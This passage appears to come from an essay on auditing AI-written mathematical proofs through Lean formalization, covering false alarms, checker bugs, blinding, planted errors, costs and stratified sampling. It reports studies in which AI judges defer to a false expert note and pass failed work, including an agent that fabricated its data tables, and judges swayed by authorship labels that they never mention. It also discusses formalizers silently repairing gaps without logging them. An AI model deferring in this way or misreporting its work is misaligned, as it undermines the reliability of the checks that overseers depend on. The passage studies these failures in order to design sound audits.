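Passing results were much more reliable than failing ones. In a separate sample, Opus disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect. Opus may have missed real errors in some of those 20, so the number of false alarms could be lower. The models could revise their Lean code only once, to fix syntax, whereas an audit's formalizers could keep trying.

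If a step keeps failing, auditors could give it to a second formalizer and also look for a counterexample or a proof that the step is false. If neither settles whether the step is correct, an expert has to decide. AI graders are not yet a good substitute. In the Ramanujan Challenge, three of the smaller Claude and GPT models marked down 28% of the prose proofs that the experts had judged correct. When the organizers gave the models summaries of the proofs and code, the share rose to 36%.

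False alarms can even arise before anyone starts on the mathematics. The sixth chapter of OpenAI's August release concerns a problem in quantum information. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how their own review project reported an apparent error in one of its lemmas. The lemma contained the condition

1/(n − |D|) × Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ

where the sum runs over every i outside the set D. The bar over Wᵢ means that the event Wᵢ does not happen, so the condition is about the probability of failure. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, turning failure into success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula and could even have supported a counterexample to it. The project withdrew the objection after someone looked at the typeset page.

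*PAPER2LEAN* also begins by extracting text from a PDF, so an audit that used a similar system would run the same risk. Auditors should give formalizers the author's source files when available, and compare every reported error with the original page before counting it.

### Bugs in the checker

In 2026, Lean's developers fixed several kernel bugs that could have let a false theorem through. Lean's 2026 release notes describe two, fixed within a week of each other in July. To trigger either one, someone would have had to write a program designed to get a false proof past the kernel, so a formalizer working in good faith would be very unlikely to do it. But Patrick Hulin discovered one of them with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Since AI models can find such bugs, auditors who use AI formalizers should follow Breitner's advice and also run each finished proof through independently written checkers.

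One such checker, nanoda, did not have the more recent July bug, which Ramana Kumar discovered. But it had recently had a different bug, and someone constructed a proof that exploited both bugs, so auditors need current versions of every checker. *Lean4Lean* (2026) describes another checker, which can process all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel.

Auditors should also list the axioms that each proof uses. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bug outside the kernel, in how Lean's compiled code handled strings, that made it possible to "prove" anything. The false proof relied on an extra axiom that makes Lean trust compiled code, and that axiom appeared in the proof's list of axioms. With these precautions, checker bugs should distort the measured error rate far less than silent repair does.

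### A scale for the outcomes

If the formalizer can follow the whole written argument, adding only details that any specialist would supply, the proof is sound. Otherwise the auditors could record one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | What the auditors found | Flawed? | Example from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| False theorem | The conclusion is false in the setting the author meant | Yes | The stability theorem for the two Higgs doublet model |
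| Unrepaired gap | A step fails, and an expert could not fix it routinely | Yes | The unproved "fact" in the matroid solution in First Proof |
| Routine gap | A step fails, but an expert could easily fix it | No | The overlooked position R in the Erdős–Graham paper |
| Misstatement | The printed statement needs a trivial correction, and the argument proves the corrected version | Reported both ways | The set in an *Annals* theorem that has to be nonempty |
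| Unfinished | The attempt ended without a verdict | Unknown | The attempt on the unit distance disproof that lacked the necessary library |

The outcome describes the proof that the experts accepted, even if the formalizer ends up with a different one. If a step fails and the formalizer finds a long way around it, the auditors should record an unrepaired gap even though the theorem is true. Misformalization is not on the scale because it is the formalizer's mistake. The auditors would correct the formal statement and try again.

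Sienicki and Sienicki sort reviewers' findings into similar categories: confirmed errors, unresolved gaps, omissions that a reader can fill in, and checks that did not go deep enough for a verdict. OpenAI's eighth chapter shows why the last category is useful. Two reviewers read it and neither found an error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because some of the analysis was too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki list the verification as incomplete rather than average the two recommendations. An audit should likewise list such a proof as unfinished until a formalizer has worked through the compressed passages or shown that they fail.

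Unfinished proofs make the measured error rate less certain. Suppose auditors sample 200 proofs, finish 180 and find 6 of those flawed. If all 20 unfinished proofs are sound, the error rate in the sample is 6/200, or 3%. If all 20 are flawed, it is 26/200, or 13%. The auditors should publish this range next to the rate among finished proofs.

### Correcting the measured rate

Epidemiologists often have to estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes, and auditors can borrow their method. Let p be the true share of flawed proofs. The audit flags some of the flawed proofs correctly and some of the sound ones by mistake, so

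observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an audit of 1,000 proofs flags 60 of them as flawed, and that its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 97%. The corrected rate is

(0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.87 ≈ 3.4%

About 34 of the proofs are flawed. The audit caught 31 of them, and its other 29 flags are false alarms.

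When flawed proofs are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 95% instead of 97%, the corrected rate would fall to 1.2%. If the audit wrongly flagged a fifth of sound proofs, as *LeanSide* did, false alarms would far outnumber real errors and the correction would be nearly useless. Paying experts to confirm every flag is therefore worthwhile. If they dismissed all the false alarms without dismissing any real errors, the specificity would be 100% and the corrected rate would be the observed rate divided by the sensitivity.

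Silent repair would still affect comparisons between model generations. In the example, suppose experts have removed the false alarms, leaving 31 confirmed flaws per 1,000 proofs. By the next audit, the formalizers have become better at mending arguments and log fewer of their repairs, so the sensitivity has dropped to 60%. If the new models' proofs are as error-prone as the old ones, the auditors will find only about 21 flaws per 1,000. Unless they correct for the lower sensitivity, they would report that the error rate had fallen by a third.

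Auditors could reduce this problem by using the same formalizers for both generations, or by having the new formalizers redo part of the old sample. Neither would fully solve it, because newer models may make errors that formalizers are more likely to repair without noticing. The auditors would have to estimate sensitivity again for each generation, for example by planting known errors in some of the proofs. They can estimate specificity by including proofs they already know are sound. The published margin of error has to reflect the uncertainty in both estimates as well as sampling error.

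## Keeping formalizers blind to the expert verdict

Formalizers are more tempted to repair a proof silently when they already believe it is right. Suppose a proof says that each function in a sequence is bounded, and concludes that the function they converge to is also bounded. The step fails in Lean. A formalizer who knows that experts approved the proof may assume that the author meant one bound for all the functions, and add that assumption. One who doesn't know might look for a counterexample, such as the functions min(x, n) for x ≥ 0. Each is bounded by n, but they converge to x, which is unbounded. The proof then has a gap unless someone can show that its own functions share a bound.

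Telling formalizers the expert verdict may help them classify more proofs correctly, since experts are usually right, but it would make the measured error rate too low. The audit is looking for proofs that experts wrongly accepted, and a formalizer who takes the verdict into account would get those wrong.

### How context changes judgment

The closest evidence comes from AI judges that decide whether another AI agent has completed a task. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave such judges tools to check the work by running code, querying databases and inspecting files. The researchers then added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work. When the note said that a failed task had succeeded, the judges passed 12% to 28% of the failures they had caught without the note, depending on the model.

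In one case, an agent had to analyze a database of about 300,000 employees, but it made up its own tables with 12 rows. Without the note, the judge made 30 tool calls, counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. With the note, it stopped after 11 calls and rated the work 95% complete.

The two Claude models in the study usually failed differently. They did the checks, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert anyway, so telling them to check more thoroughly would probably not help. A warning not to defer to earlier reviews worked better, cutting the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note to expect, so they consider this result optimistic. Auditors would do better to remove the verdict than to ask formalizers to ignore it.

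An AI formalizer has less freedom than these judges, because the kernel rejects an invalid step whatever the formalizer expects. But the formalizer still decides how long to look for a counterexample, whether to log a repair and whether to call a gap routine.

The auditors might not notice the bias from the formalizer's notes. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), AI judges chose between two answers with authorship labels. Moving an "expert" label from one answer to the other shifted a judge's rate of choosing the first answer by up to 18 percentage points. On two datasets, the judges' explanations almost never mentioned the labels.

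Authority can sway human mathematicians too, though perhaps only when they are unsure. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, asked 190 mathematicians to rate arguments from 0 to 100, sometimes naming a famous author. Mathematicians who knew that J. E. Littlewood had written a visual argument rated it 17 points higher than those who did not. A famous name also raised the ratings of an informal argument, but not those of a textbook proof by induction. In a follow-up with 71 mathematicians, George Pólya's name did not change the ratings of a more complex proof. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that authority matters only if readers still have doubts after reading an argument. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) add that mathematicians sometimes read a proof without being fully convinced.

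These proofs were short, and an author's name differs from a referee's approval. Still, a formalizer is most likely to have doubts at a step they can't formalize in Lean, and how the audit classifies the proof can depend on that step.

Other kinds of context can also change a grade. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had AI models grade olympiad proofs from 0 to 7 with two prompts. The "blind" prompt contained only the problem and the proof, and the other added a correct solution and a marking scheme. Neither prompt included a verdict on the proof, so the study does not test the kind of blinding used in the audit.

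For one proof that human experts had given 0, the model Kimi-K2.5 gave an average of 0.69 with the blind prompt and 7.00, which is full marks, with the fuller one. It described the proof's construction as deeply flawed with the blind prompt but as "a viable reformulation" with the fuller one. The difference between the two grades was the largest in the study, and the researchers had selected the most extreme cases from three smaller models. On average, though, the fuller prompt brought the models' grades closer to the experts'.

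Auditors should still withhold known solutions from formalizers, but an adjudicator could consult one after recording a first decision.

### Blind tests in a crime laboratory

Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center has mixed invented cases into its analysts' normal work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the process. A quality division, separate from the laboratory sections, prepares evidence with a known answer, such as blood with a measured alcohol level. It makes up a suspect and an offense, then sends the evidence through the police property room like any other case. Some police officers let the division submit requests in their names. By 2018, the center aimed for test cases to equal 5% of each section's completed casework.

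By the end of 2018, the division had submitted 973 cases and the analysts had completed 901. They recognized 51 of these, or about 6%, as tests. The giveaways included handwriting too neat for a police officer, fingerprints that were "too good" and, in one batch, several blood kits with consecutive case numbers. The division learned to write more messily, sometimes with the wrong hand. Analysts get a gift card for spotting a test and pay a dollar for a wrong guess. They have to give their reasons, which the division uses to make its tests harder to recognize.

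*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 test cases in which examiners had to decide whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. All 901 results were satisfactory by the laboratory's definition, which does not count an inconclusive answer as an error. The examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled one out, but they answered "inconclusive" for 31% of the pairs from the same gun and 74% of the pairs from different guns. Many of the comparisons were deliberately difficult. An audit that did not count unfinished formalizations as errors could likewise report a perfect record while missing most of the flaws.

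The firearms section also uses blind verification. Normally, a second examiner can see the first one's notes and conclusions, but in a blind verification the section hides them. In 8 of 40 blind verifications, the two examiners reached different conclusions and resolved them by discussion. Hundl and colleagues give no figure for ordinary verifications, so we can't tell how many of these differences would have appeared without blinding.

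### A protocol for proofs

In place of Houston's quality division, an audit could use a coordinator who knows the verdicts but takes no part in formalizing or judging the proofs. The procedure could run as follows.

1. **Draw the sample after the verdicts.** Authors and referees should not know in advance which proofs the auditors will select. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised tests than on declared ones. Referees who expected an audit of a particular proof might likewise read it more carefully than usual.
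2. **Mix the proofs.** The coordinator adds rejected proofs and proofs with planted errors to the accepted ones, so that formalizers cannot assume that experts approved what they are reading. If the audit compares two model generations, each batch should contain proofs from both.
3. **Remove the clues.** These include authors, model names, grades, journal formatting and thanks to referees. The coordinator typesets every proof in the same style from its source files.
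4. **Fix the rules.** The auditors settle the outcome scale and the formalizers' instructions before anyone starts.
5. **Formalize each proof twice.** Two formalizers work without seeing each other's code or notes, and each submits a log and an outcome.
6. **Keep the adjudicator blind.** If the outcomes differ, an expert examines the disputed steps without knowing the verdict, who the formalizers were or whether the coordinator planted an error.
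7. **Reveal the verdicts last.** The coordinator releases them only after all the outcomes are final.

Publishing the list of accepted proofs before the draw would let formalizers look up the verdicts. The coordinator could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the list. After the audit, the coordinator would release the list, and anyone could check it against the hash and repeat the draw.

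*Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) shows why auditors should also settle the instructions early. The researchers anonymized exam scripts and erased the human graders' marks and comments before giving them to an AI grader. But after the first round, they looked at where the AI's scores differed from the official ones and tested clearer scoring conditions. The official scores could therefore influence the instructions, even though the AI never saw those scores. Auditors who want to refine their instructions should do so on proofs outside the sample.

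A second formalizer will help less if both tend to miss the same errors. Let q be the share of flawed proofs that each formalizer misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. Then

share missed by both = q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two formalizers each miss 20% of errors, 4% of errors get past both when their misses are independent, and 12% when the correlation between their misses is 0.5. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that AI judges' errors are not independent, so adding judges improved accuracy less than it would have if they were. Formalizers built on different models, or a human working alongside an AI system, might be less likely to miss the same errors.

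### Planted errors

A planted error is one that the coordinator deliberately puts into a sound proof. Because the coordinator knows it is there, the audit's ability to catch flaws can be measured directly. If the coordinator plants errors in 60 proofs and the audit catches 48, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 88%. If the audit also finds confirmed flaws in 4% of the accepted proofs, the corrected error rate is 4% divided by 0.8, or 5%.

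This works only if formalizers treat the altered proofs like the others. If they recognize the planted errors as tests, they may log repairs more carefully in those proofs, and the measured sensitivity will be too high for the rest.

The auditors need sound proofs in which to plant errors. Proofs that passed an earlier round would be suitable if the auditors kept the Lean code private. A planted error must be too serious for an expert to fix routinely, or the formalizer would be right to call it a routine gap. For example, the auditors could replace a uniform condition with one that holds only case by case, if the rest of the proof needs the uniform version. The audit should get credit only for finding the planted error, not for flagging some other step.

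Someone should check each altered proof before it goes into the batch. In Houston, every unexpected result came from a mistake in preparing the test. In one case, the quality division had accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. Auditors could similarly plant an "error" that turns out to be harmless.

The main weakness of planted errors is that they may be easier to find than natural ones. If the audit catches 80% of planted errors but only 50% of natural ones, the true error rate in the example is 8%, not 5%.

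How auditors make the planted errors also affects how hard they are to find. Ospanov and colleagues compared 48 olympiad solutions containing errors planted by hand with 48 containing errors planted by an AI model. AI graders agreed somewhat less with the reference grades on the handmade set, which suggests that its errors were harder to judge. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) similarly found that automated tests missed human bugs in computer programs more often than AI-made bugs, which tended to be less varied. But the natural errors in an audit are AI-made, so errors planted by people could be harder to find than the natural ones. Auditors could plant both kinds and report the results separately.

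The planted errors should also include omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), AI models detected 30% to 68% of omissions planted in reasoning about images, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. Lean makes an omission hard to overlook, because it will not accept the proof without the missing piece. But a formalizer can easily supply that piece without recording it, so omissions are a good test for silent repair.

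Auditors could use real past errors instead of planting new ones. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a collection of mathematics papers whose authors later corrected errors in them, and the uncorrected versions could go into the batch. AI systems that read the prose missed about 40% of the known errors, even with eight attempts per paper. These errors are natural, but their corrections are public. Errors that nobody has noticed are probably harder to find, so even this test may overstate the audit's sensitivity.

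### Proofs that formalizers recognize

A coordinator cannot blind formalizers to the expert verdict on a famous result. Any formalizer who works in the field would recognize the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture from its statement and know that experts had accepted it. The verdict may also be in an AI formalizer's training data, or the AI may be able to find it online.

The coordinator can cut off internet access and supply the cited papers and a fixed copy of Mathlib. A model trained before the experts gave their verdict would also help, but it might be worse at formalization than the newest model.

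Auditors should keep the proofs that formalizers recognize, since the sample would otherwise no longer represent famous results. Before the work starts, auditors can ask each formalizer about any prior knowledge of the proof or its verdict, and then publish the results with and without the recognized proofs. Asking early is better because a formalizer who has found a serious flaw can guess that experts rejected the proof. As in Houston, formalizers should give reasons for their answers, so that the coordinator can tell recognition from a lucky guess and remove any remaining clues from the next batch.

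### Questions to the author

If a formalizer asks the author what an ambiguous passage means, the answer can break the blind. The author may mention that the proof has been published, or may explain how to fix the problem instead of what the text meant.

But a ban on questions could make the results less accurate. When its developers ran *PaperFormalizer* on their paper about treatment effects, it spelled out 94 readings that the text had left implicit. Only the authors could settle four further points, including whether a constant could depend on the sample size. A formalizer who guessed wrong on such a point could find fault with a sound proof or formalize a different theorem.

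An AI-written proof may have no author to ask about its meaning. The model that wrote it can produce an explanation, but this may be a new argument rather than a record of what the text meant. The experts who accepted the proof can explain how they read it, but the audit is testing their verdict.

When the formalizer has a question, the coordinator could therefore have them list the possible readings, ask the author or the experts to choose one, and tell the formalizer only which one they chose. If the proof had a planted error, the coordinator would answer from the original proof without revealing the change. If the answer required an assumption missing from the text, the formalizer would log that assumption as a repair.

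If nobody can answer, the formalizers could try each plausible reading. If the proof works under some readings and fails under others, the auditors should report the error rate both with and without counting it as an error. Most of the ambiguities in the *PaperFormalizer* case did not need an author's answer, so restricted questions should be rare enough to weaken the audit's blinding only slightly.

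## What one audited proof costs

AI has made Lean code so much cheaper to write that most of an audit's budget would now pay for people. Auditing one proof involves five kinds of cost:

- preparing the text for blind formalization;
- machine formalization;
- writing background mathematics that Mathlib lacks;
- expert review of the formal statements;
- adjudication of suspected errors.

### Machine formalization

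The best cost data for research papers come from Bai and colleagues, whose AI agents formalized 20 papers on optimization. They measure the work in tokens, the fragments of words that AI companies charge for. Each paper took between 11 million and 275 million tokens, with an average of 111 million. The papers total 411 pages, so the average was about 5.4 million tokens per page, though individual papers ranged from 1.2 million to 11.5 million. In the three papers for which Bai and colleagues count the two stages separately, writing the statements took 22% of the tokens and proving them took the rest.

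The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Terra costs $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Cached input, which the model has recently processed, costs only $0.20. The totals for the 20 papers combine all three kinds, so any dollar figure depends on an assumed mix. Agents reread the same files at every step, so most of their tokens are probably cached. If 90% were cached, 8% were new input and 2% were output, a million tokens would cost

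0.90 × $0.20 + 0.08 × $2 + 0.02 × $12 = $0.58

and the average paper would cost about $65.

| Cached input | New input | Output | Per million tokens | Average paper | Most expensive paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 2% | $0.58 | $65 | $160 |
| 70% | 25% | 5% | $1.24 | $138 | $341 |
| 0% | 95% | 5% | $2.50 | $278 | $688 |

Even without caching, the average paper would cost less than $300. But these figures leave out the cost of extracting the text, polishing finished proofs and building a supporting library, which the team did first. An audit would also need more attempts per proof, because the formalizers must follow the written argument and log every departure from it.

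A model with a lower price per token does not always save money. Bai and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on three of the papers. Like Terra, it completed all 81 proof tasks, but it used 3.4 times as many tokens. It would be cheaper for proofs only if its tokens cost less than about 30% as much as Terra's.

### From forty hours a page to 17 hours a paper

A 2005 rule of thumb from Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk is that a person takes about a week, or forty hours, to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook (quoted in Cook 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). At that rate, formalizing an average paper from the optimization set, which is about 21 pages long, would take more than 800 hours, even if research were no harder to formalize than a textbook.

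Cook supposes that research is 20 times harder to formalize. On that assumption, formalizing the 166 pages of OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) would have taken 132,800 hours of human work, or 800 hours per page. The paper reports that formalization and verification took 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that found the proof.

Cook concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude. But this compares hours of labor with elapsed hours, and many agents can work at once. OpenAI did not say what the 17 hours cost. Its researchers estimated that running the agents that found the solution cost millions of dollars, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

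The 17 hours also did not produce everything an audit would need. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they sometimes prove different things. One lemma concerns the equation Nφ = F on a two-dimensional torus, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction. The paper claims that bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to control m derivatives of the solution φ.

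The paper breaks F into waves of different frequencies k. Solving for φ can enlarge each wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, while the four extra derivatives of F contribute a factor of (1 + |k|)⁻⁴. The product, (1 + |k|)⁻³, has a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a less efficient general lemma, so it needs m + 5 derivatives and establishes a weaker bound.

The Lean code also replaces a bound on the fluid's pressure with another one, which it proves by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But auditors would have to formalize the paper's own versions of these steps, which would add to the 17 hours.

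### Missing library material

In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a system called AutoformBot on 26 textbooks. It spent about a week on each book and formalized 2,855 of their 4,007 statements, or 71%. It used 183 billion tokens, which the team weighted by typical prices, counting an output token as five input tokens and a cached token as a tenth of an input token.

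AutoformBot ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.6. *LLM API Pricing 2026* (gentic.news, 2026) lists a later version, Opus 4.8, at $5 per million input tokens. If Opus 4.6 cost the same, the project cost about $916,000, which is roughly $35,000 per book, $220 per page or $320 per finished statement.

A textbook page cost $220 and a research page about $3, partly because AutoformBot, which formalized the textbooks, used an older and more expensive model, and partly because it had to build much of the background itself. Its cost per finished statement ranged from about $17 in a real analysis course, which needed only 2,224 lines of Lean, to about $3,100 in a course on Lie groups, which needed 50,594. Bai and colleagues had already built their library, partly from a textbook on convex analysis. If the library had cost as much as an average AutoformBot book, it would have added about $1,800 to the cost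 of each of their 20 papers.

Formalizing Fermat's last theorem is an extreme case. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude used about six billion output tokens over 11 days, on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* multiplies this by Fable 5.1's public price of $50 per million output tokens and gets $300,000. That figure leaves out input tokens and is only an illustration, since Anthropic does not pay its own public prices.

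Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages, so $300,000 comes to about $2,300 a page. Claude also had to formalize much of the mathematics that the proof uses without proving, and the result is more than five times the size of Mathlib. By comparison, Kevin Buzzard received £1 million to run his own formalization of the theorem over five years.

Smaller projects can cost far less. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem in three days using three personal Claude subscriptions. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

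Later projects can reuse such material, which spreads the cost. However, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* notes that its code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept, and *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* reports that people still do nearly all the work of adapting AI-written code for Mathlib. Auditors could use the unadapted code, but they would have to keep it working with their own version of Lean.

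### Expert time

Two experts checked each of the 20 optimization papers, which averaged about 25 items each. If an expert needs 15 minutes to compare one item with the paper, the two experts together need about 12 hours per paper. At $100 an hour, their work costs $1,200 per paper, nearly 20 times the estimated machine cost.

Fifteen minutes is a guess, and some statements take much longer. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that the right reader could read OpenAI's 223-line statement on Connes's rigidity conjecture in an afternoon. But deciding whether its definitions together express what Connes meant could take days, and only a specialist in the field who is fluent in Lean could do it. They recommend using Mathlib's definitions to reduce this work, but an audit would increase it by also checking the intermediate claims.

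### A simple sum

Let T be the cost of preparing one proof's text, M the cost of machine formalization, L the proof's share of the cost of new library material, and R the cost of statement review. Let A be the cost of adjudicating one disputed proof, d the share of proofs that need adjudication, and s the share of attempts that end with a verdict. Then

cost per completed audit = (T + M + L + R + dA) / s

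The costs are averages over all attempts, including unfinished ones. Suppose auditors sample 200 proofs of about 20 pages each, pay experts $100 an hour and have every proof formalized twice.

| Part | Assumption | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the text | 2 hours | $200 |
| Machine formalization | Two runs at $65 | $130 |
| Library material | Four textbooks at $35,000, shared by 200 proofs | $700 |
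| Statement review | 25 hours for both Lean versions | $2,500 |
| Adjudication | 10 hours for one proof in five | $200 |
| Total | | $3,730 |

If 90% of the attempts end with a verdict, each completed audit costs about $4,100. Human work accounts for 78% of the total. These estimates are rough, but human work would remain the largest cost under most plausible assumptions.

Machine formalization and library material are the parts getting cheaper. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of Terra by 20% and of Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by about 80% (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). But even if both parts became ten times cheaper, a completed audit would still cost about $3,300. Auditors would save more by having both formalizers start from one reviewed set of formal statements, which would halve the review and lower the cost to about $2,800. However, a mistake in the shared statements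 would mislead both formalizers.

Software could take over some of the text preparation. Statement review and adjudication will stay expensive as long as they require people who know both the field and Lean.

Failed attempts can cost more than successful ones, because a formalizer may keep working until its budget runs out. If nine formalizations cost $65 each and a tenth stops at a limit of $500, the machine cost per finished formalization is $1,085 / 9, or about $121. The AutoformBot team stopped working on a book once each new success required exponentially more computing. Auditors should set a limit in advance and state it in tokens for a particular model. If they set it in dollars and prices fell, the same limit would buy more computing, so the next audit would finish harder proofs and the two audits' error rates would not be comparable.

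The right limit is hard to guess. On the morning of the fifth day of the Fermat project, the agents' plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an important theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

Published costs often leave out failed attempts. OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on each of the ten results it released in August, but it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success (Willison, 2026). Kallel and El Louadi want companies to report abandoned attempts, total spending and the human hours that went into formalization and review. Auditors should publish the same figures.

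The auditors also have to pay for the proofs that the coordinator adds to the batch. Adding 60 proofs with planted errors to a sample of 200 would raise most of the costs by nearly a third.

### Formalizing every proof instead

If machines can formalize a paper for $65, formalizing 1,000 accepted proofs would cost $65,000, and sampling may look pointless. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* would require authors to formalize proofs they get from language models, partly because they do much less work than other authors. The Leiden Declaration, a statement of norms that many mathematicians have endorsed, asks for formalizations only where they are feasible and appropriate. Anthropic expects it to become common for authors to publish a formal proof with the written one.

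Anyone who only wants to know whether the theorems are true should prefer to formalize all of them where possible. Some proofs can't be formalized yet because they rest on mathematics that nobody has formalized.

There are also too few experts to review all the statements. In the example above, each proof takes about 29 hours of human work. At that rate, one person working full time would need about three years (5,800 hours) for a sample of 200 and about 15 years (29,000 hours) for all 1,000 proofs. Kallel and El Louadi point out that cheaper formalization increases the number of Lean proofs but not the number that experts can review. If the specialists in a small field can spare 200 hours a year and each review takes 20, they can review ten proofs a year, regardless of what tokens cost.

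Somebody would also have to formalize the backlog of accepted proofs, which other mathematicians may already be using. If mathematicians corrected the errors in their new papers while formalizing the proofs, there would be no evidence of which errors expert readers would have missed.

Cheap formalization could still make the sampling more efficient. Auditors could run a formalizer on every accepted proof, and experts would review only those where it got stuck or logged a substantial repair, plus a random tenth of the others, weighted to represent all the others.

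## Dividing the sample by field and difficulty

Auditors who can formalize only a few hundred proofs must choose how many to take from each field. In a simple random sample, every proof has the same chance of selection, so most of the sample will come from the fields with the most AI proofs. Suppose a list of 1,000 accepted proofs contains 500 in combinatorics, 300 in analysis and 200 in algebraic geometry. A simple random sample of 100 would contain about 20 proofs in algebraic geometry, but it could easily contain 13 or 27 by chance. Smaller fields might hardly appear. In a random sample of 200 conjectures drawn by Jenne and colleagues, seven fields had one conjecture each.

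In a stratified sample, auditors divide the list of proofs into strata, decide how many to take from each stratum, and then draw that many at random. This lets them take extra proofs from a small field, or fewer from a field whose proofs take more work to formalize.

### Weighting the results

If the auditors sample some fields more heavily than others, they can't just divide the number of flawed proofs by the size of the sample. They have to weight each field by its share of the list. Let N be the number of proofs on the list and Nₕ the number in stratum h. If the auditors formalize nₕ proofs from that stratum and find xₕ flawed, then

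estimated error rate = Σ (Nₕ/N) × (xₕ/nₕ)

where the sum runs over all the strata. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's chance error, is the square root of

Σ (Nₕ/N)² × pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ

where pₕ is the true error rate in the stratum. This formula slightly overstates the chance error when the sample is a large part of the list.

### Spending the budget

Formalization costs vary widely. On Vals AI's *ProofBench*, a test of writing proofs in Lean, three Claude models solved every problem at average costs of $0.56 to $2.70, while the formalization of Fermat's last theorem would have cost about $300,000 at public prices. Auditors with a fixed budget should therefore sample fewer proofs from expensive fields, but still enough that the estimate doesn't depend on a handful of them.

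Formalizing one more proof from a stratum reduces the squared standard error by about (Nₕ/N)² × pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ². If the proof costs cₕ, dividing by cₕ gives the reduction per dollar. The auditors have spent their budget as well as possible when this figure is the same in every stratum, since they could otherwise gain by moving money from one to another. Solving for the sample size gives

nₕ proportional to Nₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) / √cₕ

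Suppose the auditors have $300,000 for the list above, and assume the following error rates and costs. For combinatorics, the formula gives 500 × √(0.02 × 0.98) / √500, or 3.13. It gives 1.46 for analysis and 0.61 for algebraic geometry. Multiplying all three by 32.1 uses up the budget, and rounding to whole proofs gives the sample sizes in the table.

| Field | Accepted proofs | Error rate | Cost per proof | Proofs to audit | Total cost |
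|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 500 | 2% | $500 | 100 | $50,000 |
| Analysis | 300 | 5% | $2,000 | 47 | $94,000 |
| Algebraic geometry | 200 | 8% | $8,000 | 19 | $152,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 4.1% | | 166 | $296,000 |

Algebraic geometry gets about a ninth of the audits and half of the money. If the auditors find two flawed proofs in each field, the weighted estimate is

0.5 × 2/100 + 0.3 × 2/47 + 0.2 × 2/19 ≈ 4.4%

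Without the weights, the estimate would be 6/166, or 3.6%, which is too low because the sample contains so few of the proofs most likely to be flawed.

The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 1.7 percentage points. A simple random sample costing the same would contain about 122 proofs and have a standard error of 1.8 points, so stratification improves the overall estimate only about as much as a 10% larger budget would. Its main advantages are that the auditors can guarantee some coverage of each field and can tell whether a change in the overall rate comes from the proofs or from the mix of fields.

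The auditors can learn very little about algebraic geometry from the 19 audits in that field. If 8% of the field's proofs are flawed, they still have about a one in five chance of finding none. If they find one flawed proof, the 95% confidence interval for the field's flaw rate runs from 0.1% to 26%, and if they find two, from 1.3% to 33%. To estimate the rate to within about five percentage points, they would need to formalize roughly 73 of the field's 200 proofs, which would cost $584,000, nearly twice the budget for the whole audit.

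Auditors who mainly want to compare fields could audit 28 proofs from each field for $294,000. This would make the estimate for algebraic geometry somewhat more precise, but raise the standard error of the overall rate to 2.1 points. Before drawing the sample, they should decide whether they care more about comparing fields or estimating the overall rate.

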